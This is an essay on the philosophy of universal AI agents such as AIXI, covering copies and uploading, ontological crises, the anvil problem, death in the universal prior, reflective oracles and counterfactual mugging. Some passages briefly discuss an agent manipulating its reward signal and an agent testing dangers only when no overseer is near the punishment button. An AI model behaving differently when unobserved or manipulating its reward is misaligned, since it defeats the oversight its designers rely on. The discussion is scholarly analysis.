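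In uploading, the engineers destroy the original after copying it. Programs with hardware addresses then print nothing more, while those with memory addresses print the blue room. If the engineers have often moved AIXI from one machine to another, its history will favour memory addresses. But the history would be the same if every move had ended one conscious subject and created another with the same memories. AIXI's equation has no term for this difference, and determines only what a machine with that history does next.

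In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) considered agents like AIXI that can be teleported. The slides for *The Multi-Slot Framework* describe a set of slots, each holding one agent, and an environment that can copy agents into other slots or delete them. Agents make predictions for several future selves instead of one, so they don't need a single address, but someone still has to decide how much each future self counts.

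### Goals that mention conscious beings

AIXI can ignore consciousness because its only goal is reward. Designers who want an agent that cares about conscious beings would need a utility function that identifies those beings.

Suppose a hospital robot has a perfect model of its ward. State 417 occurs in patients after an injury and leads to crying. State 92 occurs in training dolls after pressure on a sensor and leads to a recording of crying. The robot must relieve as much pain as possible, and it has time either to treat one patient or to reset ten dolls. It should treat the patient if only state 417 counts as pain, but reset the dolls if both states count. The robot's predictions are the same in both cases, so better predictions would not show which utility function its designers should have given it.

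An agent faces a more general problem when it replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their ontology, the objects and states in their model. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

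De Blanc points out that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, and the set of possible percepts never changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent may try to manipulate that signal.

His alternative is to translate the new model into the old one. $U$ gives the utility of each old state, and a map $\phi$ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of $U$ under that distribution. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model approximate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings.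 He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting with one set of probabilities when another is correct.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five positions. A search program produced the following map after ten runs from random starting points:

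| New position | Old position, with probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The unmarked matches are practically certain. The new right end gets a utility of 1 and the other positions get 0, so the agent still goes there, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in old position 2, the middle of the new corridor would have had a utility of about 0.5.

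De Blanc's method works for the corridor, but it requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states have, and Porter rejects that assumption. Suppose an old model contains patients in pain and a new model contains only particles. The map would match "in pain" with the arrangements of particles whose causes, effects and outward signs were most similar. A doll that imitated a patient well enough would count as a patient, even if it felt nothing. The method also requires programmers to assign the original utilities in a model they understand, so people would still supply the meaning, as Porter said they must.

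De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He suggested studying how people cope with ontological crises. For instance, many people who stopped believing in souls went on caring about each other, but nobody has written down the procedure they used.

### Replies to Porter

Many philosophers would deny that a perfect state machine leaves anything out. Functionalists hold that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, such as following injury and leading to avoidance. On this view, a model that contains the role already contains the pain, even if nothing in it has that name. One reader of Porter's post compared this to a list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky, which can be complete without mentioning the Evening Star because it includes Venus, which is the same object.

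Porter answered that functionalism is too vague. Suppose someone sees a flash of red when a thousand copies of some molecule take part in a brain process, and sees nothing when only one does. He asked whether there is a flash with 569 molecules. An engineer can leave such intermediate cases undefined in a transistor, so long as they rarely occur, but Porter thinks an experience must either occur or not. A reader replied that experiences may come in degrees. Porter said that every degree must then correspond exactly to some physical state. But a functionalist can accept this and say that nobody yet knows what the correspondence is.

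Even if functionalism is true, the hospital robot still has to know which functional roles constitute pain. Two functionalists may agree on every prediction about an elaborate doll and disagree about whether it is in pain. The robot therefore needs a definition of pain, which it can't get from its percepts. If functionalism is true, though, pain can be defined in terms of states and causes, and the robot's designers could write that definition down.

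Other readers replied that an AI could recognise consciousness without feeling it. One compared this to recognising a teacup, which people do easily without being able to explain how. An AI could learn from examples that people had labelled. But anyone who doubts that an object is a teacup can try pouring tea into it, and there is no similar test for whether an octopus or an upload is conscious. In these cases, the AI would be predicting what label those people would have given.

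A robot can do better than copy labels, because it has to model why people talk about pain. On the ward, it would find that state 417 causes the patients' complaints, while a recording produces the dolls' cries. If "pain" means whatever normally causes people to report it, the robot has a good reason to treat the patient. Porter allows qualia a role in causing behaviour, so he can't object that the model leaves out this cause. The robot still couldn't tell whether a machine was in pain if a different internal process produced the machine's sincere-sounding reports.

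Porter conceded much of this. He wrote that an AI without feelings could start from an assumption about which states are felt, then work out facts about kinds of pain that no human has ever had. He still claimed that such an AI "would have to be told that state X is 'pain'". Another reader doubted even this, and suspected that an AI without feelings might reject the computational theory of mind if that theory is false. That seems possible only if the theory's falsehood affects something the AI can observe, or if the AI can judge theories by something other than their predictions and length.

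In 2014 an anonymous AIXI specialist, commenting on a critique of AIXI, wrote that debates about consciousness are irrelevant to building general AI. AIXI's equation supports this, since it needs only percepts and rewards. A reader of Porter's post, who also wanted only a machine that worked, asked when questions about consciousness would ever come up. Porter replied that it would be hard for the machine to act ethically without knowing who is conscious. The specialist and Porter can both be right, because the specialist's claim is about capability and Porter's is about goals.

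### Theories that include the observer

AIXI's hypotheses describe the world as a source of percepts for AIXI, whereas physicists describe it without reference to any particular observer. Several theories try to connect the two descriptions using the mathematics of program length, and each has implications for copies of an observer.

Hutter's theory addresses a problem with very large universes. The whole numbers written one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) form a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. A very short program prints this string, but the string is useless for prediction unless we know where in it we are, and specifying that place takes as many bits as the record itself.

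Hutter concludes that a complete theory needs two programs, $q$, which prints the universe, and $s$, which extracts one observer's data from it. We should choose the pair with the smallest total length, $\ell(q)+\ell(s)$, among those that reproduce the observer's past data exactly. Locating an observer in our universe adds little to the total. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person, or 111 in all. By comparison, he guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps a tenth of that if written as briefly as possible.

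This explains how an agent with only its own data can have good reason to believe in a vast universe that isn't centred on it. In the two-room case, it selects the room with the shorter address, so the answer still depends on the reference machine. It also assumes that an observer's experience is a single growing string of bits. Hutter's example of an observer is a video camera, and any program $s$ that extracts such a string qualifies, so the theory doesn't distinguish a conscious being from a camera.

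Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that sensory data are not the whole of experience, since damage to the visual cortex changes what a person sees even if the eyes send the same signals. He replaces the data with a sequence of mind-states, each of which encodes the state of the entire brain. He then derives how much weight someone in mind-state $a$ should give to the welfare of mind-state $b$:

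$$w(b\mid a)\;\propto\;2^{-K(b\mid a)}\quad\text{(roughly)}$$

Here $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ when given $a$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a copy that takes 10 more bits to describe than an exact duplicate counts for about a thousandth as much. This gives AIXI's designers a way to share concern among copies. But Leuenberger's prior covers all strings of bits, most of which have nothing to do with minds, and he relies on a utility function, which he doesn't define, to measure how much pleasure or suffering each one contains. He only expects strings unlike minds to have negligible utilities, so the theory assumes an answer to the question of which strings feel anything.

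*Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain, which will destroy his body, and then run a simulation of him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a former physicist, says that this isn't a real question, because the patient already knows what will happen to his body and to the computer. No outside test could settle it, since the simulated man will say that he woke up whether or not the patient did. Müller finds it absurd to conclude that the patient has nothing to expect.

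Müller's theory treats what one will experience next as the fundamental question and rests on two postulates. The first is that a person at a given moment is only an abstract pattern, called a self state, which determines everything there is to say about the person's past and future. The second is that the next self state is random, with probabilities given by a universal method of induction. In the simplest version, self states are strings that grow by one bit at a time, and the method is Solomonoff's. AIXI uses the universal prior to represent uncertainty about the world, whereas Müller takes priors of this kind to be the law that determines what happens to a person.

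Müller derives the existence of an external world from these postulates instead of assuming it. He argues that most agents will find that their observations fit an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. The theory also implies that switching off a simulation does not, in general, end the lives of those inside it. In principle, the answer to the patient's question is a probability that depends on his self state and on the simulation. But the simplest version of the theory uses infinitely many universal priors, so it gives no single number where they disagree.

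The theory assumes that a finite amount of ordinary information can describe a person. In its simplest version, a self state can't lose information, although people forget things, and Müller is still working on this. He hopes that success with ordinary predictions will count as evidence for predictions that only the patient can check. That evidence is weak, because theories can make the same predictions about everything public and different ones about the patient. Müller gives the example of a contrived theory on which patients wake up only if the hospital room was below 30 °C during the scan. No published experiment could refute it, so the case against it rests on simplicity. He also says that neither physics nor his theory directly addresses whether an agent is conscious. Some self states belong to conscious beings, but the postulates don't identify which.

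Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the physical world but changes how the agent locates itself in it. Kosoy explained the theory to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent like AIXI can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. It also needs bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into the numbers its camera will send, and these rules are far more complicated than the laws.

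Kosoy illustrates the problem with a towel thrown over an agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. For an agent like AIXI, the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of a percept. To a physicist, the hypothesis is absurd because the laws of nature don't refer to that camera.

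In Kosoy and Appel's theory, hypotheses describe the universe as if from outside. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code runs. It expects to see the inputs that the code receives there, and it can mostly ignore a universe where the code never runs. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory handles cases where no single hypothesis is exactly right. The agent considers sets of probability distributions and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility.

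A copied agent would find its code running in both the red room and the blue room, without needing extra bits to select one of them. This assumes that there is a fact about which programs a physical object is running, and that the agent is its program. Porter rejects the second assumption for conscious minds, because he thinks a simulation of a mind has no experiences. Even if that assumption is correct, the hospital robot could search the ward for every place where a given program was running, but it could not choose between the patient and the dolls until its designers specified which programs count as being in pain.

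## Whether AIXI can understand its own destruction

Any machine that approximated AIXI would be a physical object that an anvil could crush. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "anvil problem" for the worry that such a machine might drop an anvil on itself because it does not model its computation as depending on its hardware.

The worry comes from the form of AIXI's equation, whose alternating maxima build in the assumption that the agent will choose the best action in every future cycle. Each program in the mixture takes those actions as input and returns percepts. A program can describe a world where the actions stop having any effect, but not one where an anvil changes how the agent chooses them, because the choosing happens outside every program. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no program can contain a working AIXI that an anvil could destroy.

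*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, and she is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff. She can also reason about herself and change herself.

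AIXI would not necessarily destroy itself. Suppose AIXI runs on a robot and earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1. It assigns probability $p$ to programs that output a reward of 1 in every cycle after a direct hit from the anvil, probability $q$ to programs that output 0, and the rest to programs that still output 0.5. The expected reward from dropping the anvil is then $p+0.5(1-p-q)$ per cycle, which is more than 0.5 exactly when $p>q$. Without evidence about anvils, AIXI could drop the anvil or not, depending on small differences in program length.

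### Small punishments

In *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue on the LessWrong Wiki, Rob Bensinger argues that this is hard to fix. The character Rob speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and an invented character, Xia, defends AIXI.

Xia proposes that the programmers reduce the agent's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, so that it learns to leave anvils alone without any concept of death. Rob has three objections. The agent learns what the programmers think is deadly, so it won't avoid a danger they overlook. It also learns to expect only a small, brief punishment, which it might accept for the chance of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. And it will notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it has reason to test the cliff when nobody is there. Xia suggests punishments that grow as the agent gets closer. Rob replies that the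 final one would have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything the agent does.

Xia next tries changing the prior. The programmers could delete every hypothesis that predicts good rewards after clear signs of death, but they would have to specify in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might send just before the agent is destroyed. They could put the agent through a simulated hell first, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Rob thinks that the agent would either test this belief and lose it or become afraid of other things too. The programmers could also include programs that halt in the prior. Rob answers that printing the history so far and then halting takes a longer program than printing the same history and carrying on. An endless row of zeros may be a good guess after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4,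 but an agent that arrives at a cliff has a long and complicated history in which every run of zeros has ended.

Rob's point about length is strongest for programs that only extend a pattern. But a program that simulates the laboratory and prints the signal in the camera's cable doesn't need an extra rule for death. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the cable goes dead, and the program prints whatever it normally prints for a dead cable. It would need extra code to keep printing pictures.

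A harder case is an anvil that crushes the computer but misses the camera and the motors. The simulation can't compute AIXI's choices from the simulated computer, so it has to take them as input from outside and send them to the simulated motors. Unless it also contains a rule that links the computer to the motors, it predicts that the robot's arm will keep responding to commands after the computer is destroyed.

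Xia's last argument is that AIXI eventually does as well as any computable predictor, including one that understands its own hardware. Rob answers that such a predictor must first predict percepts better than its rivals. But until the anvil falls, programs that differ only in their predictions about what happens afterwards have been equally accurate.

### Learning about a body

Three AIXI specialists replied to Bensinger anonymously. One imagined AIXI running on a fantastic chip inside a robot with sensors, motors and a receiver for rewards. This agent would not distinguish the end of all observation from seeing black forever with a fixed reward, and its hypothesis class contains many worlds like that. It may drop an anvil on itself before it learns that anvils do harm, but so may any learner, even one that knows its own algorithm. Engineers could keep the robot away from such experiments,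 as adults do with small children.

The specialist gave a similar answer about damage to the chip. If the command for the left arm starts moving the right arm at cycle 718, that is just another environment, and AIXI can learn it by watching its arms. Engineers could hold a magnet near one fuse and let the robot see its arm slow down. After enough such experiences, the programs that predict best would be those that link the state of the chip to the movement of the arms, and they would predict that the arms stop responding to commands if the chip is crushed.

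Designers could also fit sensors that lower the reward when something strains or heats the body. AIXI would learn to avoid whatever sets them off long before it had a good model of its body, and nobody would have to define its body for it. People seem to rely on something similar. One reader pointed out that some people who can't feel pain blind themselves, lose limbs to neglected sores or die jumping off roofs to impress their friends. If so, human caution depends less on understanding death than Rob suggests.

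Cole Wyeth thinks critics have overstated AIXI's philosophical problems. He reports that Hutter always insisted AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly managed fine. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before they realised they had different ideas of what AIXI should do when its history contains actions it didn't choose.

Suppose engineers put an electrode into the robot's computer. AIXI chooses "left", but the current changes this to "right", and the right arm rises. On the usual definition, the history then records the action "right". The right arm normally rises after "right", so AIXI has nothing to explain and treats the odd action as if someone else had briefly taken control and made a bad choice. In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores this record and recalculates what it would have chosen, given its percepts. It gets "left", but the camera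 shows the right arm rising. If this happens whenever the current is on, the agent gives more weight to programs in which interfering with the computer changes the robot's movements. An anvil would be a large and permanent interference, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

Wyeth proved that under any such interference, this agent does exactly as well as AIXI would in an environment whose rules included the interference. Fox's *Anvil Problem*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions the idea as a possible practical patch. The patch depends on engineers carefully doing some harmless damage first. Wyeth couldn't prove that the agent would understand upgrades. An approximation to AIXI makes better choices with more computing power, and it might come to see its earlier, poorer choices as interference that a faster computer would reduce.

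### Death as missing probability

AIXI's prior contains something that resembles death. Some programs stop printing, either because they halt or because they loop forever without output. The probability of such a program doesn't go to any next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. A distribution with this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure. Because of the halting problem, no program can remove all the programs that stop printing in advance.

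Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. After history $h$ and action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all percepts $e$. If only two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying. Without a next percept it can't take another action, so the loop ends.

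Hutter's original equation counts only programs that print until the horizon, so a program that stops printing early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it printed before stopping. Martin and colleagues use a later form of the equation, which weights each reward by the probability of surviving to receive it. They prove that an agent using this form values the end of output exactly as it would an inescapable state with a reward of 0 forever, because there are no further rewards to add.

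The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose a robot that knows its environment can carry on for ten cycles at a reward of 0.6 each or drop an anvil that will certainly end the interaction at once. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward:

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 |
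| Drop the anvil | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | Carry on | Drop the anvil |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference, because every future of the same length loses the same total. Here, however, the future in which the agent dies has no rewards to subtract from. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment, avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. The designers could prevent this switch by adding an explicit death state that gives a reward of −1 per cycle, which would make the anvil's value −10.

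Martin and colleagues suggest that the switch could be useful as a tripwire, since an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of growing more powerful. They admit that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a serious design problem.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can learn about its risk of death only from cycles it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky world, where it has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle, and a safe world that is otherwise identical. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9, so that world's probability falls to 26% after ten cycles and about half a percent after fifty. Out of a thousand such agents in the risky world, about five would survive fifty cycles, and all of them would be almost sure they were in the safe world. Their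 updates follow Bayes's rule correctly, since survival is more likely in the safe world. Death would be evidence for the risky world, but a dead agent can't update on it. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes tends to zero, however dangerous that path is.

An agent that never goes near the edge of a cliff doesn't become reckless in this way. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". While the agent stays back from the edge, "the fall would kill me" and "the fall is harmless" predict the same percepts, so what it observes doesn't change their relative odds.

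The missing probability may not be a probability of death. A program that prints nothing more until it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture may never print again, even though nothing in the world it describes has come to harm. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of dying, and they suggest treating it as ignorance. It could then belong to any continuation, and a cautious agent assumes the worst one.

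The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a perilous action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe has a value of 1. If the ending is treated as death, always taking the perilous action has a value of only 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle, the lowest reward available, so the perilous policy has a value of 4/3 and the cautious agent chooses it.

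For the robot with rewards from −1 to 0, the change has the opposite effect. The worst continuation gives a reward of −1 in each of the ten cycles, so the anvil has a value of −10 and the robot leaves it alone. The two readings are equivalent when the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### Treating actions as data

A more direct repair is to let the agent's hypotheses explain its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before this paper.

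Joint AIXI learns differently from AIXI because it also weights programs by how well they predict actions. Suppose program A assigns probability 0.5 to each action taken and 1 to each percept received, while program B assigns 1 to each action and 0.9 to each percept. AIXI scores only the percepts, so A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 1/0.9 in each cycle. Joint AIXI multiplies the action and percept probabilities, giving 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so it shifts weight towards B even though B is worse at predicting percepts.

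Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to predict correctly even in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. AIXI learns this rule, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

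The result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter use this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices are hard to reason about, since they don't come from any distribution in its hypothesis class. Joint AIXI might never produce the harmful sequences itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

They also find that a small change, scaling up the probabilities of the next symbol to total 1, removes the failure. The predictor then eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, provided that the interaction never ends. Whether this extends to environments with chance is unknown. Together, the two theorems imply that in the copying environment the unscaled probabilities keep totalling less than 1, rather than that the predictor keeps favouring the wrong percept. If the missing probability is read as the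 chance of death, as Martin and colleagues read it, joint AIXI would go on expecting to die in a world where nothing can hurt it.

Self-knowledge can also cause problems. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, which makes the claim about the $10 true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the claim is true if it is provable, and the agent can prove that this is so. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and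 takes the $5. AIXI can't make this mistake, because it never reasons about its own choice as a fact about the world.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they don't. If each could predict the other perfectly, neither could settle on a choice, because one of them would always want to switch. AIXI can't even consider the hypothesis that its opponent is another AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable and so isn't in its own hypothesis class.

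*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an imagined device that answers questions of the form "does machine $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $M$ may itself consult the device. The device must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, it may answer at random.

This last rule deals with paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", so an oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows random answers in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle handles every such question consistently.

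An agent can use the device to make decisions. Suppose action 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and action 0 has 0.5. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the device whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is "yes", so the agent takes action 1. It never has to simulate the other agents in its world, which might be simulating it in return. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, both agents choose heads half the time.

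Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, replace the ordinary programs in AIXI's mixture with machines that can query a reflective oracle, so that the new agent can reason about worlds containing equally powerful agents. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this agent may also be easier to approximate than AIXI, because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists and a randomised program could use it to produce increasingly accurate approximations of the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who don't know what game they are in and shows that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium when they use Thompson sampling.

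These results idealise the world as well as the agent. In the theory of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, the laws of physics must run on machines with access to the agent's own oracle. The agent must also be given a model of what each action would cause, so it avoids the problem of the two notes. There are also many reflective oracles, and somebody has to choose one, much as somebody has to choose AIXI's reference machine. The choice can change what agents do. If two drivers must choose a side of the road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, and some oracles lead them to the left and others to the right.

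The agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the theory's main limitation. They don't know how the agent would treat improvements to itself. A real machine has to decide whether a faster chip is worth the risk of installing it, but the agent in this theory would gain nothing from one.

### What kind of failure this is

Most of the anvil problem looks like a repairable gap in the model. AIXI can represent a future without percepts or without working arms, and with suitable training it can learn what leads there. In the debate under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one critic agreed that he wasn't claiming that Solomonoff's updating rule is unable to learn such facts. He objected that the model "doesn't quite capture what I'm looking for" and that better approximations of AIXI wouldn't be enough to build a general AI.

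But finding the repairs took philosophical ability. When the electrode moves the wrong arm, the usual AIXI records its actions but has no step for considering whether "my action" should mean what it chose or what its body did. Wyeth and Hutter noticed that their dispute depended on this definition, and Wyeth worked out an alternative and asked which of the two describes people better. AIXI could learn to predict what he wrote, but it would keep using the old definition.

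A model of the hardware cannot determine how bad destruction would be. A robot with rewards from −1 to 0 may predict exactly how the anvil will break its computer and that no percept will follow. If its equation counts the missing future as 0, the highest possible reward, it will still drop the anvil.

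## When updating on evidence loses money

The second half of Dai's claim, which applies even to an agent with a perfect prior, is that updating is sometimes a mistake and that an agent built to update could not recognise it as one. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* gives no example, but Vladimir Nesov had described a well-known one a year earlier, in 2009, called counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

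An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails, when the predictor asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. A thousand agents who each played once and followed the paying policy would together gain about five million dollars. But an agent that has seen the coin land tails and updated gives tails a probability of 1. It refuses because paying would now cost it $100 and bring nothing in return.

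The agent's updated belief is correct, because the coin did land tails. If the agent makes a mistake, it is ignoring heads when it chooses, even though its payoff on heads depends on what it would do on tails. So the example is an objection to choosing by updated beliefs alone.

Ordinary problems contain no such link. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can work out the best action for each forecast separately, because what happens on a dry day doesn't depend on what they would have done on a wet one. Updating on the forecast and then choosing gives the same result as planning beforehand. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a related theorem in 2006, which says that someone choosing in advance how to respond to each possible piece of evidence should expect the most accurate beliefs from following Bayes's rule, on any suitable measure of accuracy. The theorem assumes that accuracy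 in each case depends only on the beliefs held in that case, so it doesn't cover a predictor that pays people on heads for what they would have done on tails.

In each of AIXI's programs, the next percept depends only on the actions and percepts so far, so AIXI can recalculate in every cycle and still follow the plan that had the highest expected reward at the start. For every problem its programs can describe, it already does what an agent that never updated would do. But its programs can't properly describe the coin-toss problem. A program can contain a fixed guess about what AIXI would have done on tails, or the output of some simulation, but either is held fixed in AIXI's equation whatever AIXI chooses. Refusing to pay is therefore better under AIXI's prior, even for a plan made before the toss. To make AIXI pay, its designers would have to let its hypotheses depend on its whole policy,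 as well as change how it uses evidence.

AIXI could learn to pay if the game were repeated. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent in a repeated game should pay now to improve its chance of getting the $10,000 later. One program in AIXI's mixture pays out on heads if the agent paid the last time the coin landed tails, a rule that depends only on past actions. A fair coin lands heads once, on average, before the next tails, so if the rule holds and enough rounds remain, paying $100 brings in about $10,000. AIXI would pay once it gave such programs a probability of slightly more than 1%, unless other programs rewarded it for refusing.

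### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published another example in 1997, about a driver with a poor memory. On his way home he will pass two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

Since he can't tell the exits apart, he needs one rule for both. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, his expected payoff is

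$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

Suppose he sets out with this plan and comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so he thinks there is a 60% chance that this is the first. If he now looks for the best $p$ to use from here on, he maximises

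$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

and gets $p=1/3$. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits has an expected payoff of 1, which is less than the 4/3 he started with. He has seen nothing on the road that he didn't expect to see.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver has miscalculated. At any exit he controls only what he does there, so he should assume that he will follow the plan at the other one. Continuing is then worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This seems to me a good defence of updating here, since the loss came from a mistake about what he was deciding.

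The problem can't arise for AIXI, which remembers its whole history and can therefore always tell one exit from the other.

### The updateless answer

In 2009, Dai proposed a general answer to such problems, which became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, where a policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. It then takes the action that this policy assigns to its current observation. It pays the $100, because the policy of paying is worth 4,950 in expectation. In the driver's case, it continues with probability 2/3.

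The most direct objection is that the agent who pays has thrown away $100, because the coin has landed and this agent will never see the $10,000. LessWrong Wiki notes that Nesov himself saw that the popular LessWrong slogan "Rationalists Should Win" might be a reason to refuse. Its *Counterfactual Mugging* article also separates problems where an updateless policy helps the agent in its present situation from those where it helps other possible selves, and puts this problem in the second group. Further calculation can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept all the numbers but disagree about which expected value should guide the choice. AIXI's equation assumes an answer to that question.

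Another objection concerns the prior. The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probabilities of 0.5 come from, since the person deciding knows that the coin landed tails. If the prior probability of heads is $p$, paying is the better policy when $10{,}000p > 100(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 1%. Even an updateless agent would refuse if its designers built it after the toss and gave it a prior that excluded heads.

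The agent must also consider predictors it never meets. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the agent will instead meet a rival predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Paying is then worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000q$, so the agent should refuse if $q$ is more than about 1/3. An updateless agent that meets the original predictor still has to use the value of $q$ it started with, so the rival continues to count in its calculation.

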